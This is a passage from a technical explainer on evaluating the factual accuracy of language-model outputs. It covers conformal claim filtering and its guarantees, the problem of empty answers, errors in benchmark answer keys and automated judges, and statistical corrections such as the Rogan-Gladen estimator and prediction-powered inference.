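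1. Collect n calibration answers, split them into claims, label each claim true or false, and give each one a filter score.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which every kept claim is true. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the cut-off, this value is the highest score of any false claim in the answer. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible value.
3. Sort the n values from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1) · (1 − a)⌉, where a is now the allowed failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
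4. Use that value as the cut-off for all new answers.

Suppose one calibration answer has five claims, with scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.31, and the claims at 0.63 and 0.31 are false. The value for this answer is 0.63. At that cut-off the filter keeps the top two claims and drops the other three, including the true one at 0.50.

Now suppose there are nine calibration answers and a is 0.2. The rank is ⌈10 · 0.8⌉ = 8, so the method selects the eighth smallest value. If the sorted values are

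0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.41, 0.52, 0.63, 0.88

then the cut-off is 0.63. In a new answer about Vannevar Bush, a birthplace that scores 0.90 would stay and a number of children that scores 0.40 would go.

This works because a new answer has a value of its own, even though nobody has labelled its claims. If the new answer comes from the same source as the nine others, its value is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten. In eight of those ten cases, the value is no higher than the cut-off, so every claim the filter keeps is true. The guarantee does not depend on the model or the quality of the filter score, though a poor score leads to a high cut-off and short answers.

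### What the guarantee covers

If no two values are equal, the guarantee is

1 − a ≤ P(the filtered answer contains no false claim) ≤ 1 − a + 1/(n + 1)

The probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration answers and the new answer. These answers must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

The guarantee covers the share of answers that contain no false claims, not the share of claims that are true. Suppose that 80 out of 100 filtered answers contain one true claim each, while the other 20 contain ten claims each, half of them false. The filter has met its 80% target, but only 180 of the 280 claims (64%) are true. If all 100 answers contained ten claims and 20 of them included one false claim each, the filter would meet the same target, but 98% of the claims would be true.

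The guarantee also does not apply to each topic separately. If 80% of the subjects are well known and 20% are obscure, a filter could succeed on 97.5% of the well-known subjects and only 60% of the obscure ones and still reach 90% overall.

Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a looser version that requires only a minimum share of each answer's claims to be true, such as 70% for biographies, but they found that it saved few claims from removal.

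### How many claims the original experiments dropped

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, using 50 prompts for each of three tasks. They labelled the claims themselves using Google, and counted unverifiable claims as false. The table gives approximate results when claims are scored by their agreement with five new answers.

| Task | Answers without a false claim, before | After | Claims dropped |
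|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Questions from Google users | 75% | 90% | A quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | 10% |

The filter typically shortened each biography by about half, rather than removing all of some and none of others. It cut the date and place of birth and the award nominations from GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching.

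### Guarantees that vary by subject

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied a single cut-off to GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people, both famous and obscure. The failure rate varied with the number of views of a person's Wikipedia page.

Their solution is a cut-off that depends on features of the prompt and the answer, such as page views. They fit it by quantile regression, which here means finding a curve that about a share 1 − a of the calibration values fall below. For groups G chosen in advance, this gives

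P(the filtered answer meets the standard | the subject is in G) = 1 − a

The resulting filter's failure rate matched the target at all levels of popularity. It kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

The standard for these biographies was lenient, allowing up to three false claims in each. Cherian and colleagues report that if the standard had been no false claims, the guaranteed probability of meeting it would rarely have been above 50%.

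They also reversed the procedure, choosing how much of an answer to keep and letting the guaranteed probability vary. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often to get a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across a set of medical questions, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer. The guaranteed probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed success rates well.

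A better filter score keeps more claims without weakening the guarantee. At a fixed 90% level on the medical questions, the agreement score kept 24% of the claims on average, and a learned combination of four scores kept 39%.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that a probability that changes from answer to answer is unsuitable for high-stakes uses. They keep the probability fixed and calculate a separate cut-off for each group from that group's calibration answers alone. They also object to setting an answer's value by its highest-scoring false claim, because one badly scored claim can then have a large effect.

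Their method instead estimates the probability that each claim is true by combining the judgements of several models. It sorts the claims from most to least probable and keeps them in that order until the product of their probabilities would fall below the cut-off. For claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a cut-off of 0.90 keeps three claims. If the estimates were right and the claims independent, the product would be the chance that all the kept claims are true. These conditions don't hold in practice, so the method calibrates the cut-off on labelled answers. Noh and colleagues report that it kept substantially more claims than the earlier methods at the same target.

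### Filters that succeed by leaving nothing

An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that counting empty answers this way makes it hard to see how little a strict filter may leave. They propose also reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim and the success rate among only those answers.

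*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. It reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of questions. The models answered using retrieved documents, so the exact figures may not carry over to answers from memory. The ranges cover all six combinations of model and question set.

| | No filter | 90% target | 95% target |
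|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that met the standard | 56–76% | 89–91% | 96–97% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with any claims left | Not reported | 32–78% | 10–51% |

Suppose 90% of filtered answers succeed but only 32% contain any claims. Empty answers count as successes, so all the failures are among that 32%, and about 31% of the non-empty answers contain an unsupported claim. If 78% of answers were non-empty, the figure would be 13%. Stricter targets produce more empty answers, but *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which tested models that choose what to search for, found that the success rate among non-empty answers also rose with the target.

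Trivial claims cause a similar problem. If a filter kept only the triple stating that Vannevar Bush was human, the answer would still count as non-empty and successful. Chen and colleagues therefore also check whether the filtered answer contains enough correct information to answer the question. For a crawl, the investigator could exclude such triples before calibration or count only the kinds of fact that matter.

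### When the calibration answers don't match the new ones

The guarantee can fail if the new answers differ from those used for calibration. When Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate sometimes fell below the target, especially when the target was high. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration answers restored the success rate but left many more answers empty.

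A shift from common to obscure subjects is a particular danger for crawls. In LLMpedia, for example, a cut-off calibrated on the first few steps would be of little use for most of the encyclopedia. The investigator should draw calibration subjects at random from the whole candidate set. Leaving out subjects that have no usable reference would reintroduce the shift, because most of them are obscure. Counting their unverifiable claims as false, as Mohri and Hashimoto did, avoids this but raises the cut-off. Wrong labels also distort the cut-off.

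The rank k can't exceed the number of calibration answers, n, so the failure rate a can't be lower than 1/(n + 1) unless the filter drops everything. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 calibration answers, and five groups with separate cut-offs need at least 95 in total.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but an investigator normally has only one. The next table shows how much the true success rate of a single cut-off can vary around an 80% target, assuming exchangeable answers and no tied values.

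| Calibration answers | Rank used | Lowest possible a | Standard deviation of success rate | Chance that it is below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 10% | 12 points | 20% |
| 99 | 80 | 1% | 4 points | 1% |
| 999 | 800 | 0.1% | 1 point | Almost 0% |

Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into a calibration half and a test half, and measured a standard deviation of about 9 points across the splits.

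### Guaranteeing the precision of a list

Someone building a knowledge base probably cares more about the overall share of false claims in it than about whether each subject's entry is error-free. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) warns that the usual conformal cut-offs do not generally control the error rate among accepted answers, so controlling that rate takes a different calculation.

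*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), a paper on models that describe images, sets the cut-off with a method that also works for text. The investigator fixes a list of possible cut-offs before looking at the labelled claims. For each cut-off, the investigator counts the false claims among those kept and calculates an upper confidence limit on the share that are false. The investigator then chooses the lowest cut-off whose limit is at or below the target. Testing several cut-offs makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each test must be stricter.

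With a single cut-off, 59 kept claims with no errors are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such claims are false. With ten possible cut-offs, the number rises to 104. The labelled claims should be a random sample of the whole candidate set.

Even a perfect filter has to drop many claims if the candidate set is poor. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a share μ of the claims is false and at most a share a of the kept claims may be false, then

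share dropped ≥ (μ − a) / (1 − a)

In the example at the start, 25% of the claims are false. Getting that down to 4% means dropping at least 88 of the 400 claims (22%). The filter with a cut-off of 0.5 dropped 150, so a better score could keep up to 62 more claims at the same precision.

Kotte calculated this minimum for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the models answered 44% of TriviaQA questions and 80% of Natural Questions wrongly, so any filter would have to withhold at least 38% of the TriviaQA answers and 78% of the Natural Questions answers to get the error rate down to 10%. Kotte also tested cut-offs calibrated on one dataset and applied to another. In 16 cases, the error rate was above the target before filtering, and in 14 of those it was still above the target afterward.

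## How errors in the reference distort the result

The scores, probes and cut-offs in the previous sections depend on judging claims against a reference. Some of those judgments are wrong, which distorts results most for accurate models. When nearly all of a model's claims are true, most of its apparent errors can be mistakes in the reference or by the judge.

### Kinds of error

Most documented cases come from audits of question sets, because each question has an official answer that an auditor can check. Auditors have looked closely at MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions.

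Some official answers are wrong. HLE placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye, in the brain's reticular formation. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected this to the midbrain.

Other reference answers were once correct but no longer are. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) found machine-learning questions that rely on past knowledge and may no longer apply. They also warned that MMLU's law and accounting questions could become outdated when standards change.

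Some questions are too ambiguous to have an answer. One MMLU question begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16", but contains no equation 16. The law questions often assume US law without saying so, so a model that answers for another country will be marked wrong.

The reference may also list only one of several valid answers. In one MMLU logic question, the answer key counts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent. Sources can disagree too. Gema and colleagues checked MMLU's answer to a question about how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013, and found one source that seemed to confirm it and another that conflicted with it.

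When a check has only two labels, gaps in the reference can cause correct claims to be counted as errors. Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted six of the ten claims in GPT-5-mini's article on the computational linguistics conference, but Saeed and Razniewski found support for five of them on other websites. A two-label check would have counted all six as errors.

Finally, the grader can make a mistake even when the reference is right. *SimpleQA Verified* describes a question about who governed Assam in early 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa and added the dates of his full term. When the researchers ran the automatic grader ten times on answers with correct added details like these, its grades often differed between runs.

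### What the audits found

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of 57 subjects. More than 9% had an error, and in virology 57% did. The estimated error rate for the whole exam is lower, at 6.49%, because the subjects differ in size but the sample had the same number of questions from each.

These errors can change rankings. On all the virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% and ranked 16th. On those without errors, it scored 93% and tied for first place. The new ranking is not reliable either, because only 43 virology questions were free of errors. The ten models compared scored from 86% to 93% on them, a difference of at most three questions.

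Harder question sets seem to contain more errors. Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba accepted 668 of HLE's 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. Many revisions concerned only the explanation that comes with an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers. In a separate check of 99 HLE physics questions, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

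One reason a benchmark has many wrong official answers may be the way developers choose hard questions. Suppose 3% of the questions in a pool of 1,000 have wrong official answers, and a model answers 90% of the others correctly. If the developers keep only the questions that the model appears to fail, they keep the 30 faulty ones and 97 sound ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to about 24%.

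*SimpleQA Verified* also favoured questions that leading models failed. At one stage it removed 145 (12%) of the 1,218 remaining questions because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of the original set was faulty. The two figures measure different things, but the preference for difficult questions probably explains part of the gap. Removing the disputed questions raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 56.5%, and allowing a range for numerical answers raised it to 58.4%.

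The effect on HLE was larger. Among questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or the official answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Over the full set of text questions, it rose from 33% to 43%. The other models improved by similar amounts, and the models' ranking barely changed. Part of the increase could come from how the corrections were made. The team used models to suggest corrections, and experts made the final decisions. If the experts tended to adopt the models' answers, scores would rise whether or not those answers were right.

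### From the true share to the observed share

A simple model shows how errors of both kinds, in the reference and by the judge, change a score. Let p now be the true share of a set of claims, and suppose the check marks every claim either true or false. Its quality depends on two numbers:

- Se, the sensitivity, is the share of true claims that the check marks true.
- Sp, the specificity, is the share of false claims that it marks false.

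The claims marked true consist of correctly accepted true claims, which are a share Se · p of the total, and wrongly accepted false ones, which are a share (1 − Sp) · (1 − p). Therefore

observed share = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

The table applies this to 1,000 claims when Se and Sp are both 0.95.

| | 900 claims are true | 990 claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims marked true | 855 | 940.5 |
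| False claims marked true | 5 | 0.5 |
| Observed share | 86% | 94.1% |
| True claims marked false | 45 | 49.5 |
| False claims marked false | 95 | 9.5 |
| Apparent errors | 140 | 59 |
| Apparent errors that are really true claims | 32% | 84% |

The check is equally good in both columns. But as the model improves, it makes fewer errors, while the check wrongly marks slightly more true claims as false. About five in six of the better model's 59 apparent errors are true claims that the check marked false. Because of these mistakes in the check, even a perfect model would score only 95%.

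Wrong verdicts don't always lower a score. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the observed share is too high when p is below

(1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

and too low when p is above it. With Se and Sp both at 0.95, the turning point is 50%. For a more lenient judge with an Se of 0.9 and an Sp of 0.7, it is 75%. Such a judge makes a poor model look better and a very good one look worse, which shrinks the difference between them.

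### Correcting the score

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (observed share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the first column of the table, the formula gives (0.86 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.90, the true share. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for model judges.

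To estimate Se and Sp, the investigator needs a sample of claims with both the judge's verdict and a more reliable one, usually from people. The sample adds uncertainty of its own. Following Lee and colleagues, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √( o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ) / (Se + Sp − 1)

where o is the observed share, n is the number of claims the judge has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of false and true claims in the human-checked sample. If n is 1,000 and people check 100 claims of each kind, the margin in the example is 4.9 percentage points. It would be 2.4 points if Se and Sp were known exactly, so the small human sample causes most of the uncertainty.

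When most claims are true, uncertainty about Se matters more than uncertainty about Sp. Checking 180 true claims and 20 false ones reduces the margin to 4.1 points without any extra work. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten claims of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on whether claims are true. The correction multiplies any error in the observed share by 1/J, which is about 1.1 when J is 0.9 and 10 when J is 0.1.

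J can be low in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models judge answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the Se and Sp measured on one of them can therefore be worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. In one such comparison, the corrected scores put the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

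The correction also doesn't help when the judge finds no errors. If a judge marks every claim true and Se is 1, the formula gives 100% whatever Sp is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), about judges that monitor customer-service agents, reaches the same conclusion. When a judge reports no errors, only independent human checks can show how many there are.

### Re-checking only the apparent errors

Many people respond to a disappointing score by rechecking the claims marked false and restoring those that turn out to be true. This is understandable, because those claims were plainly misjudged, but it leaves uncorrected any false claims that were marked true.

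In the first column of the table, a perfect re-check of the 140 apparent errors restores 45 true claims. The number marked true rises from 860 to 905, so the score becomes 90.5% instead of 90%. The remaining half point comes from five false claims that the original check marked true and that nobody looked at again. In general,

score after one-sided re-checking = p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

The excess is small in this example because the check accepts only 5% of false claims. Judges that rely on memory accept far more. In the EAVer tests, Claude Opus 4.8 relied on memory and accepted 42%. The table compares the two rates.

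| True share | Score if the check accepts 5% of false claims | Score if it accepts 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 71.5% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 71.0% |

With the lenient judge, one-sided re-checking also helps bad models more than good ones. A model with a true share of 50% gains 21 points, while one at 90% gains 4.

Audits of answer keys often focus on questions where few or no models matched the official answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, reviewed an official answer only when at most one model had matched it. The review found two wrong official answers in one exam, but it would have missed any that two or more models had matched. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the last stage of the audit likewise covered only questions that no model had solved, although earlier stages covered every question.

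*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) combines the predictions of several models to find wrong labels, flagging a label when the models confidently disagree with it. The more confident the models were, the more often the flagged label was wrong. The method finds candidates for correction efficiently, but it too misses wrong labels that the models agree with.

Low confidence, by contrast, can point to a badly worded question. When Zhai and colleagues fixed faulty question wording, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 percentage points. An auditor could look for wrong official answers where models give a different answer with high confidence, and for unclear questions where their confidence is unusually low.

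### Errors that the model shares with the reference

The correction assumes that the check rejects the model's false claims at the measured rate, Sp. That assumption fails when the model has learned a falsehood from the reference, because the check will almost always accept it. One example is the Wikipedia sentence that PerplexityAI repeated about awards for the film *Kick*.

Suppose again that 900 of 1,000 claims are true and Se is 0.95, but 40 of the 100 false claims repeat errors in the reference. The check accepts all 40, along with 5% of the other 60, so it marks 855 + 40 + 3 = 898 claims true. The shared errors have raised the score from 86% to 89.8%. If the investigator uses an Sp of 0.95 measured on other claims, the correction gives

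(0.898 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 94.2%

The corrected score is now further from the true 90% than the uncorrected one. Measuring Sp on the model's own claims would solve the problem, but only if the people measuring it consult independent sources. They would then find that the check rejected 57 of the 100 false claims, and with an Sp of 0.57 the formula again gives 90%. If they consult the same reference, they will accept the same 40 falsehoods and Sp will still look high.

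Some models may share errors with MMLU's answer key. Models normally score worse on faulty questions, because a model that knows the right answer won't match a wrong key. But in law and formal logic, some models scored as well or better on the faulty questions. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the questions with their official answers. The evidence is indirect, since "faulty" includes unclear questions whose official answer may still be the most sensible choice.

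### LLMpedia's check of its judge

A human check can also mislead if the investigator ignores how the sample was drawn. To test the judge that scored LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski took 33 claims for each of the three verdicts it gave based on Wikipedia. A human annotator saw the evidence and the judge's verdict, and gave a different one if it seemed wrong.

| Judge's verdict | Claims checked | Annotator agreed | Share of verdicts in the random audit |
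|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33 | 29 | 68.4% |
| Refuted | 33 | 27 | 1.2% |
| Unverifiable | 33 | 31 | 30.5% |

The annotator judged 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. The number of supported claims rose by only four, so Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the disagreements largely cancel out and that the 68.4% true rate is robust.

However, the disagreements cancel only because the sample contains equal numbers of each verdict. In the real audit, supported verdicts are 57 times as common as refuted ones. The annotator rejected 4 of 33 supported verdicts, and 4/33 of 68.4% is a loss of about 8 points. To reach a total of 37, all eight of the refuted and unverifiable verdicts that the annotator rejected must have become supported. Weighting each group by its real share gives

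68.4% · 29/33 + 1.2% · 6/33 + 30.5% · 2/33 = 62%

The balanced sample suggests that the measured rate is slightly too low, but the same data, properly weighted, suggest that it is about 6 points too high. The weighted estimate is rough because the annotator checked only 33 supported verdicts. The annotator's disagreement rate for that group could be from 5% to 27%, which would put the true rate between about 52% and 67%.

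Estimating Se and Sp from the balanced sample leads to a larger error. For this calculation, "supported" counts as marked true and the other two verdicts as marked false.

| | Se | Sp | Corrected true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample, unweighted | 29/37 = 78% | 58/62 = 94% | 86% |
| Weighted by the real shares | 97% | 78% | 62% |

The published results are also inconsistent, since they list 24 refuted claims in total but 27 refuted verdicts that the annotator agreed with. This hardly affects the true rate, because refuted verdicts are rare, but it makes the false rate harder to correct. If the annotator had changed even one of the 33 supported verdicts to refuted, the false rate of 1.2% would have risen by 2 points.

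The annotator used the same Wikipedia evidence as the judge, so the check measures the judge's mistakes and not Wikipedia's gaps or errors.

### Effects on probes and cut-offs

Wrong labels make a good probe look bad. Suppose a probe ranks every true claim above every false one, so its real AUROC is 1. If labelling errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (real AUROC − 0.5) · (A + B − 1)

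where A is the share of claims marked true that are true, and B is the share of claims marked false that are false. With 900 true claims out of 1,000 and Se and Sp at 0.95, A is 99% and B is 68%, so the perfect probe appears to have an AUROC of 0.84. With 990 true claims, B falls to 16% and the measured AUROC to 0.58, which is close to guessing. An investigator testing a filter on a very accurate model should therefore check the claims marked false by hand before concluding that the filter doesn't work. The same applies to agreement scores and confidence ratings.

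Random labelling errors affect training less than testing, because a probe fitted to many examples can average them out. Systematic errors are worse because the probe can learn them. If a check usually marks true claims about obscure people as false, the probe can learn to recognise obscurity, and it will then score well when tested against the same faulty labels.

Labelling a true claim false can raise a conformal cut-off, while labelling a false claim true can lower it. In the earlier example, the false claims in a calibration answer scored 0.63 and 0.31, so the answer's value was 0.63. If the reference wrongly contradicts the answer's top claim, which is true and scored 0.92, the value rises to 0.92 and the whole answer would have to be removed. If the check wrongly accepts the false claim at 0.63, the value falls to 0.31 and that claim would stay.

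True claims marked false make the filter stricter than necessary but don't break the guarantee, while false claims marked true can break it. The filter can become much too strict, because one wrong label is enough to change an answer's value. If an answer contains 20 true claims and Se is 0.95, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is marked false.

Errors in the reference can also make it harder to guarantee a list's precision. The earlier test for a 5% error limit required 59 kept claims without an error. If the check marks 5% of true claims as false, even a list with no false claims has only about a 5% chance of passing.

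### Improving the verdicts

The most useful safeguard is to re-check a random sample of the claims marked true as well as a sample of those marked false. The people re-checking them should not see the original verdict or know which model made the claim. LLMpedia's annotator saw the judge's verdict, and people may be more likely to accept a verdict they are shown than to reach it on their own. If investigators sample the two groups at different rates, they need to weight the results as in the LLMpedia example.

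A second annotator shows how far the verdicts depend on who gives them. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gema and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 1.0 on whether MMLU questions in formal logic contained errors, but only 0.64 for questions in human sexuality. Some of the "errors" in human sexuality are therefore matters of judgement. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake, especially if both annotators consult the same page.

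Specifying dates helps with outdated answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions whose answers don't change or whose wording specifies the time, such as who was US president in 1995. For claims from a crawl, the investigator can store the date of each piece of evidence and, where possible, add a date to the claim, since "The town has 4,000 inhabitants" may be true of the last census but false today.

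Numerical answers need a stated tolerance. *SimpleQA Verified* generally requires an exact match for counts up to 50, allows about 1% for quantities up to 10,000, and about 5% for larger ones. When asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, a model answered 8,333, but the reference answer was 8,282. The original grader marked this incorrect, but the revised one accepts it.

Some claims will remain unsettled. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain questions separately, noting why each was uncertain and what expertise could resolve it. Forcing these questions into "right" or "wrong" would have added errors to the reference.

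### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of estimating Se and Sp, an investigator can measure how far the judge's average differs from the human average on the same claims and add the difference to the judge's overall score. This method, called prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. If the judge has marked N claims and people have checked m others from the same candidate set, then

p = (1/N) · Σ judge + (1/m) · Σ (human − judge)

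where each verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose the judge marks 86% of 1,000 claims true. In a random sample of 200 others, the judge marks 85% true and people mark 89% true. The estimate is 86% + (89% − 85%) = 90%.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

p = human share in the sample + λ · (judge's share of the N claims − judge's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The investigator chooses the value that makes the estimate least variable. The table compares the methods when the true share is 90%, Se and Sp are both 0.95, the judge marks 1,000 claims, and people check 200 others.

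| Method | Expected result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 86% | 2.2 points |
| Human-checked sample only | 90% | 4.2 points |
| Correction using Se and Sp | 90% | 4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 90% | 3.7 points |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.56 | 90% | 2.9 points |

The uncorrected score has the smallest margin of error, but its range of 83.8% to 88.2% excludes the true value.

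Researchers disagree about which correction is safer. Lee and colleagues prefer the one based on Se and Sp because it stays valid when the share of true claims differs between the human-checked sample and the candidate set, whereas prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ did better, remaining accurate when the judge was poor and when its error rates differed between models.

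Prediction-powered inference suits an investigator who has a complete candidate set, because its main requirement can be met by drawing claims from that set at random. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity is more useful when the only human labels come from another set of claims, provided there is good reason to think the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both sets. With either method, the human verdicts need to be based on independent sources, or shared errors will remain in the result.
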